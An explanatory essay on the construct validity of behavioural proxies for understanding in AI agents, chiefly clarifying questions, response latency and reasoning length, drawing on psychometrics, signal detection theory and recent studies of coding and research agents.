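# Validity of Behavioural Proxies for Understanding in AI Systems

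## What a behavioural proxy is and what it can be mistaken for

A behavioural proxy is an observable behaviour that people use as evidence of something they cannot observe directly. With AI models, that is often understanding. Users and researchers cannot see whether a language model has understood a task, so they look at whether it asks clarifying questions, how long it takes to reply, and how much text it writes before answering. These behaviours are easy to measure, but it is harder to say what they are evidence of.

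Suppose a developer types "export is broken again, can you fix it" into a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs. The agent opens a few files, then stops to ask whether she means the PDF or the spreadsheet export. She says PDF. The agent works for ten minutes, writes several pages of intermediate text and returns a two-line change.

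The agent's behaviour suggests that it spotted the ambiguity in her message, recognised a tricky problem and thought it through, but there are other possible explanations. Its developer may have rewarded questions during training, so that it would have asked something even if she had written "PDF export". The product may have a planning mode that calls for a question before any edit. The ten minutes could have gone on a slow test suite or a busy server. The model may write several pages about every bug, even a misspelt label. The working two-line fix could have come from a good diagnosis or from a third guess that happened to pass the tests.

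### Constructs and confounds

Psychologists have long faced this problem, because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a hidden attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users claim it captures. They held that an investigator has to worry about it whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality in question. Understanding in AI models is such a quality, because there are partial standards for it, such as whether the finished work suits the user, but none that everyone accepts as definitive.

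Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. It is not enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead, and ambitious students would sweat too. If it measures ambition, the result should change when the threat is to the students' money, and scores should correlate with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further studies in which the scores correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense (0.45) and have almost no relation to career aims or social class. They treat the anxiety interpretation as well supported only after such results.

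People make the same step from prediction to interpretation with AI agents. For example, they might observe that a model asks a question on a third of the tasks it later fails, and conclude that it asks because it can tell that it has not understood. That conclusion goes beyond the observed frequency to a claim about a construct, and there are rival explanations. Many of them involve a confound, a third factor that affects both the proxy and the thing it is used to measure, so that the two correlate without a direct link.

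Clarifying questions are an especially tempting proxy for understanding because they have high face validity, meaning they look like the right sort of evidence. A colleague who asks a good question usually understands most of the problem already. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that research on language models often relies on face validity instead of an argument, for instance by crediting a model with insight into other minds because it answers questions about them in test stories.

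Formal tests have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models, and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. It also describes how skills outside a benchmark's subject can confound its scores. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular output format, and a model can get the format wrong even when it has the right answer.

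Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether a valid behavioural proxy requires understanding to exist as a real state inside the model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, contrasts two positions. On Borsboom's causal account, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations. Freiesleben prefers the second account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of connections and are more optimistic about finding it in a model's internal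 structure.

Researchers can test a proxy without settling that dispute. If an agent asks questions because it poorly understands what the user wants, it should ask fewer when the user supplies the missing detail, and it should not ask more merely because the task has more files.

### Request, subject and answer

The word "understanding" covers at least three things, and a model can have one without the others. Grasp of the request means knowing what the user is asking for. Grasp of the subject means having the knowledge and skill to do what the user asks. Uncertainty about its own answer is the model's estimate, stated or implicit, of how likely that answer is to be wrong.

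The agent in the example could know which export the developer means but know too little about PDF software to repair it. It could also know PDF software thoroughly and repair the wrong export. It could get both right and still give its fix only a 50% chance of working, or get both wrong and be certain that the fix will work.

Cronbach and Meehl mention a human version of the mix-up, in which students often go wrong on a test of mathematical competence because they misread the question. The examiner then mistakes their misreading for a lack of mathematical competence.

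Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to locate agents' failures in a similar way. In *PersonaCUABench*, they gave web-browsing agents 74 tasks, each in its original wording and as reworded by simulated users with different backgrounds. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the users' wording. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user raised but got a requirement wrong. Many of those failures look like trouble carrying out the task, although an agent can also fail this way because it misread the requirement.

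*When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites work by Suri and colleagues that separates uncertainty about the user's specification from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Asking the user helps mainly with the first kind. The developer can say which export she meant, but her answer does little for an agent that has no reliable knowledge of PDF software.

### What people read into each behaviour

People mostly treat a clarifying question as evidence that the agent noticed something missing from the request, and silence as a sign that it had all it needed. Some go further and treat questions as evidence of the agent's own uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this to suggest "some calibration about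 its own uncertainty", but concedes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

A high ask rate (the share of tasks or turns on which a model asks a clarifying question) does not show that the model asks in the right places, since a model that asked about every instruction would catch all the vague ones. In the browser study by Li and colleagues, only 24% of the 609 questions that agents asked concerned a requirement the user had left out. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for teaching agents when to ask, compares several methods on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Methods that asked about equally often on the vague instructions differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was necessary.

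An agent's silence is no more reliable as a sign that it understood a request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to pick out an item on a website after an ambiguous request. For the runs that ended with the right item, reviewers checked what information the agent had when it chose. In 20 of Terra's 23 successful runs and 18 of Gemini's 21, at least two readings of the request were still plausible and called for different choices. The records of those runs give no evidence that the agent had established what the user meant.

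People tend to mistake response latency, the time between a request and its answer, for deliberation. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this on 240 people by holding back the first word of a chatbot's reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote all the replies, so the wait was unrelated to how it had handled the task. Participants rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of whether the replies showed a correct grasp of the task.

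A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so the model cannot do more computation for a token when the problem is harder. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in that trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trace lets a model record partial results and build on them, so the number of steps can vary with the problem.

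Some people see thoroughness in a long trace and infer that the model has a good grasp of the subject, while others see floundering and infer that it is unsure of its answer. The way a model produces a trace supports neither inference by itself. A hard problem may require many written steps, but a model can also write many steps for an easy one. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that a correct answer can come from memorised text or learned associations without a step-by-step search, in which case a long trace may have contributed little.

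### How difficulty can create a false signal

A proxy can correlate with understanding but add no information about it once task difficulty is known. In a made-up example, a model receives 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and grasps 90 of the easy tasks and 50 of the hard ones. It asks a clarifying question on 10% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Within each group, it asks equally often whether or not it has grasped the task.

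| Tasks | Number | Tasks with a question | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, grasped | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Easy, not grasped | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Hard, grasped | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Hard, not grasped | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All grasped | 140 | 29 | 20.7% |
| All not grasped | 60 | 21 | 35% |

In the bottom two rows, the model asks questions more often when it has not grasped the task (35%) than when it has (20.7%). This gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks, though it could be mistaken for self-knowledge. The model asks more often on hard tasks, and 50 of the 60 tasks it fails to grasp are hard, compared with only 50 of the 140 it grasps. On hard tasks alone, it asks 40% of the time whether or not it has grasped the task.

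The question is still of some use for prediction. The model has failed to grasp 21 of the 50 tasks on which it asks (42%) and 39 of the 150 on which it does not (26%), so a manager with no other information has reason to check the tasks with questions more closely. The questions add nothing if the manager already knows which tasks are hard.

Pooling can also hide a real signal. Suppose instead that the model asks questions on 4 of the 10 easy tasks it has not grasped and 27 of the 90 it has, and on 5 of the 50 hard tasks it has not grasped and 2 of the 50 it has. The rates could be lower on hard tasks because users tend to run them overnight, in a mode that discourages questions. At each level of difficulty, the model asks more often when it has not grasped the task, at 40% against 30% on easy tasks and 10% against 4% on hard ones. But the pooled rates are 15% for the tasks it has not grasped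 and 20.7% for those it has, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The remedy in both cases is to compare tasks of equal difficulty or, better, several attempts at the same task.

### Confounds to look for

Difficulty was the confound in the first set of numbers, and it is the first one to check. It means how demanding a task is, and a researcher has to measure it independently of the behaviour under study, such as by how long people take to solve the task, how often a range of solvers fail, or how many steps a solution requires. It would be circular to call a task hard because the model spent a long time on it and then report that the model spends longer on hard tasks.

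Habits instilled by training matter most when someone compares models. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when it faces ambiguous tasks. A developer that adds such training to a new model has often also made it more capable. Clarifying questions then become more common as understanding improves from one generation to the next, even if the two are unrelated on a particular task.

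Settings and product design can change the behaviour without changing the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats how much an agent involves its user as a deliberate choice by the developer, even when the agent's capabilities are fixed. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested models inside different harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools and its user. Rates of asking for clarification varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9). A harness can also affect the model's grasp, for example by showing it more of the user's files, which makes the harness a confound in the strict sense.

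Task length is easy to confuse with difficulty. Renaming a function in 200 files takes more time and text than a subtle one-line repair, and gives an agent more occasions to stop and ask, even though each edit is trivial. If an agent had a 2% chance of asking at every step, independently of the rest, it would ask at least once in 18% of ten-step tasks and 64% of fifty-step tasks, even if it understood the individual steps equally well in both. Longer tasks also contain more details to get wrong, so understanding of the whole task may drop as the number of questions rises. Researchers who measure difficulty by the number of steps required face this problem, because their measure also rises with length.

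## Clarifying questions in everyday coding sessions

A February 2026 Anthropic study compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across about 500,000 interactive sessions. Both rates rose with the complexity of the user's goal, and Claude Code's rose faster. These sessions came from ordinary use, where task length, difficulty, training and product design all vary at once.

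Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from reading the underlying transcripts. The margin of error is below 0.9 percentage points at every level of complexity, so chance is unlikely to explain why the ask rate more than doubles between the simplest tasks and the most complex.

Anthropic interprets the increase more cautiously in some parts of its post than in others. Alongside the figures, it claims only "some calibration" and warns that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code drafts a plan before it edits anything, may affect the result. Near the end, it says without qualification that Claude limits its own independence by "pausing to ask questions when it's uncertain".

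Calibration normally means that confidence matches accuracy, so that someone who is 70% sure of each of many answers gets about 70% of them right. Testing an agent's calibration would require knowing its confidence and error rate when it decided whether to ask. The study reports neither, but it does show that the agent asks more on the kinds of task where it is presumably more likely to go wrong.

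### Why the agent stopped

Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message to its next stop. The third column below lists what the agent needed from the user in each case.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops | What the user had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
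| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about the program |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The meaning of the request |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | A password or token |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Consent |

Only the 13% are plainly cases where the agent didn't understand the request. An agent that asks for a database password may understand the task perfectly. One that describes two ways to repair the PDF export and asks which the developer prefers has shown some understanding, because it had to work out both repairs first. But the 13% could be an underestimate, because an agent may also offer a choice between approaches when the request is unclear, for instance if the developer never said whether speed or readability mattered more. If every such choice came from an unclear request, the share would be 48%.

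These shares cover all tasks, so they do not show which reasons become more common as tasks get harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent stops 100 times in 1,000 turns on the simplest tasks and 210 times in 1,000 turns on the most complex, and that 20 of the stops at each level are to clarify a vague request. Vague requests then account for 40 of the 310 stops, the 13% that Anthropic found. The agent stops more than twice as often on the complex tasks, but the whole increase comes from choices, test results, passwords and approvals.

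### Other explanations for the increase

Complex tasks contain more decisions that users want to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A request for a billing system involves far more planning decisions than a request to relabel a button, so an agent that refers a fixed share of them to the user will ask more questions about the billing system even if it understands each decision equally well.

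The complexity ratings may partly reflect the agent's questions. In the February study, Claude rated the complexity of requests from customers' own software using the full context, including the conversation history. If it rated the coding sessions the same way, it saw the agent's questions. A session with three rounds of questions about architecture looks more complex than one in which the agent made the same choices without asking. Anthropic could check for this by having Claude rate only the user's opening message, though the rating would still be one model's impression rather than an independent measure of difficulty.

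Users also choose which tasks to give the agent. Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from people with more experience of the tool. Those people interrupt in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and are more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. In the later study, a typical prompt from a user whom Claude rated as an expert at the task set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Longer runs give the agent more occasions to stop, but an expert's precise instructions should leave it with less to ask about. A comparison by task complexity alone cannot separate these effects.

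The design of Claude Code also affects the questions Claude asks. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes the Claude Code team's three attempts to improve them. The team first added questions to the tool Claude uses to submit a finished plan, which worked poorly because the model had to deliver a plan and ask about it in one step. Next the team asked for questions in a special text format, which Claude did not produce reliably. The version that worked was a separate tool, AskUserQuestion, which opens a dialog box and halts the agent until the user answers.

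Claude can call the tool at any point, but the team prompted it to do so particularly in Plan Mode. People have more reason to plan a large job than a small one, so this prompting would raise the ask rate on complex tasks regardless of what the agent understood. The tool also helps ensure that Claude gives the user several options. If the tool was already in use during the sessions that Anthropic studied, this may help explain why choices between approaches are the most common reason for stopping.

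Instructions can also lower the rate of clarifying questions. *Proceed Without Asking*, a post by Milco on a personal blog, quotes an instruction that Claude Code reportedly added to the model's prompt. It tells the model to assume that the user is not watching and cannot answer mid-task, and to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request. Milco found the instruction on a personal machine and speculated that Anthropic was withholding it from business accounts or testing it on some users. If this one user's report is accurate, two customers could send the same request to the same model, and one could get a question while the other gets a finished edit.

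### A much lower count from public logs

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging of their work with coding agents. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, a share they describe as "much lower" than Anthropic's. Users interrupted the agent more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

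Several differences could have contributed to the gap. The developers in *SWE-chat* are self-selected early adopters, most of their sessions are more recent, and their median turn lasts about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data. The two teams may also have counted clarifications differently. Whatever the cause, a rate that varies this much between two samples of the same product cannot directly measure how well the model understands its tasks.

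Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back on the agent's finished work in about 46% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Even if all of the agent's questions had led to pushback, more than 42% of turns would have had pushback and no question. Some of this is the normal back-and-forth of programming, and a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. A user may also push back because the code has a bug, not because the agent misunderstood the request. Still, the agent often worked without asking and then delivered something the user did not accept as it was.

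### Knowing enough to ask

An agent may ask no questions because it has no gaps in its knowledge, or because it knows too little to notice them. Miyake and Norman (1978) studied this problem in people in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*. They had noticed that at a research seminar on computer techniques intended for beginners, the beginners asked few questions, while more expert programmers asked many and eventually dominated the discussion. They proposed that learners ask few questions about material far beyond them, the most about material well matched to their knowledge, and few about material they have already mastered.

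To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates with no knowledge of computers or text editors. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple text editor. All 60 then read a manual for a different editor, one or two sentences at a time, and said aloud every question and thought they had. The experimenter never answered. Half of each group got an easy manual, which used plain language and began with concrete examples, and the other half got a hard manual, which was more technical and began with abstract concepts. The average number of questions per person was as follows.

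| Learners | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained | 6.5 | 19.1 |

Training reduced the number of questions about the easy manual and increased it for the hard one. The interaction is statistically solid, but the evidence for the increase is weaker than the evidence for the reduction. On the easy manual, the trained group asked less than a third as many questions as the novices. On the hard manual, they asked only 2.9 more on average, with standard deviations of about 10 in both groups, and the difference is significant only after adjusting for how talkative each person was. Miyake and Norman based that adjustment on the number of questions each person had asked earlier, while reading deliberately obscure rules for an unfamiliar board game. The novices who went on to read the hard manual had happened to ask the most questions about the game, so the adjustment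 lowered their score the most.

The experiment tested only two levels of knowledge and two manuals, so the inverted U remains a hypothesis that fits the four averages. The result does count against the simpler theory that people ask in proportion to the gaps in their knowledge, because novices with the hard manual should then have asked the most questions. These novices turned back to earlier pages an average of 2.7 times, compared with 1.3 for novices with the easy manual, which suggests that they had not simply given up. Miyake and Norman concluded that they were trying to follow the text but did not know what to ask.

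In a simple model, an agent can ask clarifying questions at the same rate whether it understands most of a task or very little of it. Let k be the share of a task's requirements that the agent already knows. Suppose its chance of noticing any particular gap is also k, because noticing a gap takes knowledge, and that it asks about every gap it notices. It then asks about k(1 − k) of the requirements. An agent that knows 90% of an easy task's requirements asks about 9% of them. On a harder task, where it knows 70%, it asks about 21%. On a task where it knows only 10%, it asks about 9% again.

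The increase from 9% to 21% resembles the one Anthropic found. But the same agent asks as little about a task it hardly understands as about one it has almost mastered, so a manager cannot tell the two apart from the ask rate alone.

Suppose a developer reports that "export is broken again" in a project that has both a spreadsheet export and a PDF export. An agent that has opened only the spreadsheet code doesn't know the PDF export exists, so it asks nothing and may repair the wrong one. An agent that has searched the whole project finds both exports and asks which one she means. An agent that has also read yesterday's error log sees that only the PDF export failed, so it doesn't need to ask. The agent knows more in each case than in the one before, but it asks a question only in the second.

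The human result doesn't fully carry over to coding agents. Miyake and Norman told their learners to voice every question, and asking had no downside for them, whereas an agent's question can halt the work. An agent can often search the files for an answer, while the learners could only wonder aloud. A language model may also produce a fluent question out of habit, without having found a gap in what it knows. The experiment also varied how well the learners knew the subject, while many of an agent's questions are about the user's request.

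### What records of real use can establish

Records like these are good evidence of how often agents ask clarifying questions, what they ask about and how users respond, in conditions that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They can also show the effect of a product change. If a company instructed its agent to ask less when working with a randomly chosen half of its users, the difference in ask rate between the two halves would measure the instruction's effect.

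It is much harder to tell from these studies whether a particular question was necessary. Anthropic's study has the larger sample, but its researchers could not read the sessions. *SWE-chat* is smaller, but anyone can read its logs and check whether the project files already contained the answer to a question, or whether the user's reply changed what the agent did next. Even a reply that changed nothing would not prove that the question was unnecessary, because the user may have picked the option the agent already favoured when the agent had good reason to think she might not.

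Sessions in which the agent asks nothing are even harder to assess, because there is no question to examine. If the user later corrects the work, the agent may have misread the request, written a bug, or done what the user wanted before the user changed their mind. A reader of the log can sometimes tell which, but often has only the original message, which may be as ambiguous to the reader as it was to the agent. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing a piece of information from a complete request, so that they know in advance what the agent should ask.

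## Clarifying questions when information is deliberately removed

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on agents that carry out long tasks. They took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed some of what the user originally asked for, producing 285 underspecified variants. Of these, 100 came from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use outside software tools; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real code repairs; and 85 from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace.

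A language model first picked out the pieces of information in each task's instructions, such as a file name or a date range. It scored each piece from 0 to 1 for criticality (how badly the task would fail if the agent used the wrong value) and for guessability (how easily the agent could work out the right one). The priority score is criticality × (1 − guessability). The exact name of an output file scores 1 if a wrong name would fail the task and the agent has no other way to learn the right one. The name of an equally critical input file scores only 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents.

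The model then deleted one or two pieces and tidied the wording. For example, one task asks for a formatted copy of a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells. After the deletion, the agent still has to change their colour, but the instructions no longer specify which colour to use.

Some deletions make no difference, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each variant several times to classify it. They called a variant outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the runs ended in different states, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. They discarded variants in which the deletion had created a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "Find all users", which an agent can do without asking anything. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

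Agents could question a simulated user through a tool called ask_user. GPT-4.1 played the user and was given the complete instructions, the shortened ones and the deleted pieces. It answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its own judgement on everything else.

This design separates missing information from task difficulty much better than Anthropic's usage data does, because the complete and shortened versions share the same files, tools and steps. Pu and colleagues also chose tasks that agents could do with complete instructions. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to succeed at least once in three attempts. TheAgentCompany was too hard for that standard, so they accepted tasks on which the reference models reached at least half of the intermediate goals on average.

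### How often the models asked

Pu and colleagues report three measures of asking. Ask% is the share of runs in which the agent used ask_user at least once. Questions per run is the average number of questions in only those runs. Gain per question is the percentage-point improvement from having the tool, divided by the total number of questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions on MCP-Atlas and its success rate rose by 32 points, a gain of 0.17 points per question.

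The table shows each model's Ask%, with the change in its success rate in brackets. A model succeeds on a variant if at least one of three attempts meets every requirement.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32.0) | 87% (+6.5) | 81% (+22.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31.0) | 48% (+7.1) | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32.0) | 79% (+5.9) | 11% (0.0) |
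| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26.0) | 18% (+4.8) | 12% (+4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21.0) | 32% (+4.2) | 0% (−1.0) |

Task difficulty does not explain these rates. All five models did worse on the complete tasks from TheAgentCompany than on those from MCP-Atlas, but four of them asked for clarification less often on TheAgentCompany. Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete MCP-Atlas task and 61.5% of those from TheAgentCompany, yet it asked in 73% of MCP-Atlas runs and 48% of TheAgentCompany runs. The share of outcome-critical variants was about the same in both (50% and 47%).

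A higher ask rate did not always bring a larger benefit either. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked so many more questions that its gain per question was only 0.07. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a gain of 4.8 points on 85 variants, or about four more tasks solved.

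The coding results show why it is hard to interpret a lack of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but without the tool it solved 79% of the shortened tasks, more than any other model. On the 31 outcome-critical variants, it solved 45% without the tool and 48% with it, while GPT-5.2 solved none without it and 71% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently often recover the missing detail from the code, so it was sometimes right not to ask. But it failed about half of the outcome-critical variants while rarely asking questions.

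These rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Pu and colleagues told every agent that its task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Few users attach such a warning to a request.

### When asking has a stated cost

Pu and colleagues also tested whether describing the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would change how often it asked clarifying questions. They added one of three descriptions to its instructions and reran it on the same MCP-Atlas variants. Gain here means the increase in the average share of intermediate goals the agent reached.

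| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | +23.3 points |
| In a live session, waiting to answer | 266 | +25.6 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | +23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | +16.7 points |

The model asked the waiting user more than twice as many questions as it asked the very busy one, although the tasks and the deleted information were the same. A manager who compared the two sets of records by ask rate would see a large difference caused entirely by one added note.

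The gain per extra question also shrank. With no description, the model asked 62 more questions than it asked the very busy user and gained another 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per extra question. With the waiting user, it asked 80 more and gained another 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question.

### Hits and false alarms

Pu and colleagues do not report how often the agents asked questions when the instructions were complete, so even GPT-5.2's 97% on MCP-Atlas may not reflect skill at noticing missing information.

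Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to notice missing information from a general readiness to ask questions. A hit is a question asked when information is missing, and a false alarm is a question asked when nothing is missing. A researcher could compare two models by giving each 100 underspecified tasks and 100 complete ones, then counting their hits and false alarms.

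| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall ask rate | Questions asked when something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 of 100 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90 of 100 |

Both models produce clarifying questions on half of all tasks. Model A does so just as often when the instructions are complete, so its questions don't indicate whether information is missing. When model B produces a question, there is a 90% chance that something is missing.

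The usual summary of this difference is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The normal score is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1.28 for 90%, and about −1.28 for 10%. Model A's d′ is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, and model B's is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56.

The formula assumes that the agent has noisy internal evidence that information is missing, and asks when this evidence passes a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for complete tasks and another, equally wide, for underspecified ones. d′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. An agent with a d′ of 1 might have a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. If its threshold drops, these rates might rise to 84% and 50%. With equal numbers of both kinds of task, the agent would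 then ask on 67% of tasks instead of 50%, but it would be no better at telling the two kinds apart.

A lower threshold for asking could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more questions when the user was described as waiting. To confirm this, Pu and colleagues would need the model's hit and false-alarm rates under each description.

The benign variants can roughly stand in for complete tasks, since agents can succeed on them without asking. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% of runs on benign ones, for a d′ of about 0.44. When Pu and colleagues had the model write an explicit plan first, the rates were 77% and 88% respectively, and d′ fell to about −0.44. They suggest that planning surfaces more uncertainty, but by this measure the additional questions came mostly on benign variants, where the agent didn't need to ask.

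These figures are only suggestive, because there were just 15 benign variants. Benign variants also lack a piece of information, so asking about it is not clearly a mistake. Pu and colleagues report GPT-5.2's overall ask rate as 73% in this comparison but 87% in their main results, and do not explain the difference.

Some tests, such as *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), penalise needless questions as well as missed ones, so an agent cannot get full marks by asking about everything.

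*CLEAT* counts a decision as correct if the agent asks about a vague instruction or goes ahead with a complete one. If v is the share of vague instructions, this judgement accuracy is

v × hit rate + (1 − v) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

Some methods in the *CLEAT* comparison ask equally often on the vague instructions, so any difference in their accuracy must come from false alarms. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had a judgement accuracy of 65.7% without extra training, 77.5% after learning from demonstrations and 84.0% after the training that *CLEAT* proposes.

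Larger models were not much better at judging when to ask a clarifying question. Qwen3-14B scored 55.7% on a set of travel-planning tasks, more than double Qwen3-4B's 26.7%, but its judgement accuracy was only 70.1%. Task skill and this judgement can therefore improve at very different rates.

### Noticing a gap without asking

An agent can also notice that something is missing and choose not to ask. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, they studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of the agents. In 176 of 203 cases, the researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. The additions mostly concerned scope (such as a time period or population), technical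 terms, and preferences about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in questions from three benchmarks. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognizing a gap. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 192 responses. The table shows the results for one of the benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench, when all the removable details were missing from the questions.

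| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

DR Tulu-8B recognised a gap in 52% of its responses, compared with about 45% for GPT-5.4. Counting only clarifying questions would suggest that GPT-5.4 noticed gaps far more often, because DR Tulu-8B almost always dealt with them by making an assumption. On the other two benchmarks, all three agents showed no recognition of a gap in at least 73% of responses to questions with information removed.

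Even "no recognition" is based only on the agent's answer and recorded reasoning, so it could include gaps that influenced the search but that the agent never mentioned. The agents also had a reason not to ask the user about gaps, since they had no tool for doing so mid-task and would have had to stop without a report. Their instructions contained no hint that a question might be incomplete, whereas Pu and colleagues warned their agents.

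In three of the four kinds of underspecified question, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no sign of detecting the gap. This does not mean that detecting a gap makes an answer worse, because the severity of the gap may be a confound. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may detect mainly the serious gaps, while the gaps they miss are often small enough to fill with a sensible guess.

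Citations were little help in detecting that an agent had misjudged the request. One question was about using nebulised (inhaled) tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu-8B wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the questions they checked, the share of citations that supported the agent's claims did not change significantly when details were missing.

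### Fewer questions with similar success

Training can change how many questions a model asks without a matching change in how many tasks get done. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask clarifying questions about software bug reports. In their experiment, one model reads a shortened bug report and writes all its questions at once. A simulated user answers them from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug. The coding agent is the same every time, so differences in the results come from the questions and answers.

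They trained CLARITI in two stages, first on examples of suitable questions and then with reinforcement learning. The second stage rewarded questions that did not repeat the report, were specific to the bug, had answers in the complete report, and sought the kinds of information most closely associated with a successful fix. The table gives results on 250 bug reports, including results for versions of CLARITI that lacked part of this training.

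| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, trained on examples only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| CLARITI, without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI, without the reward for useful information | 2.2 | 32.0% |
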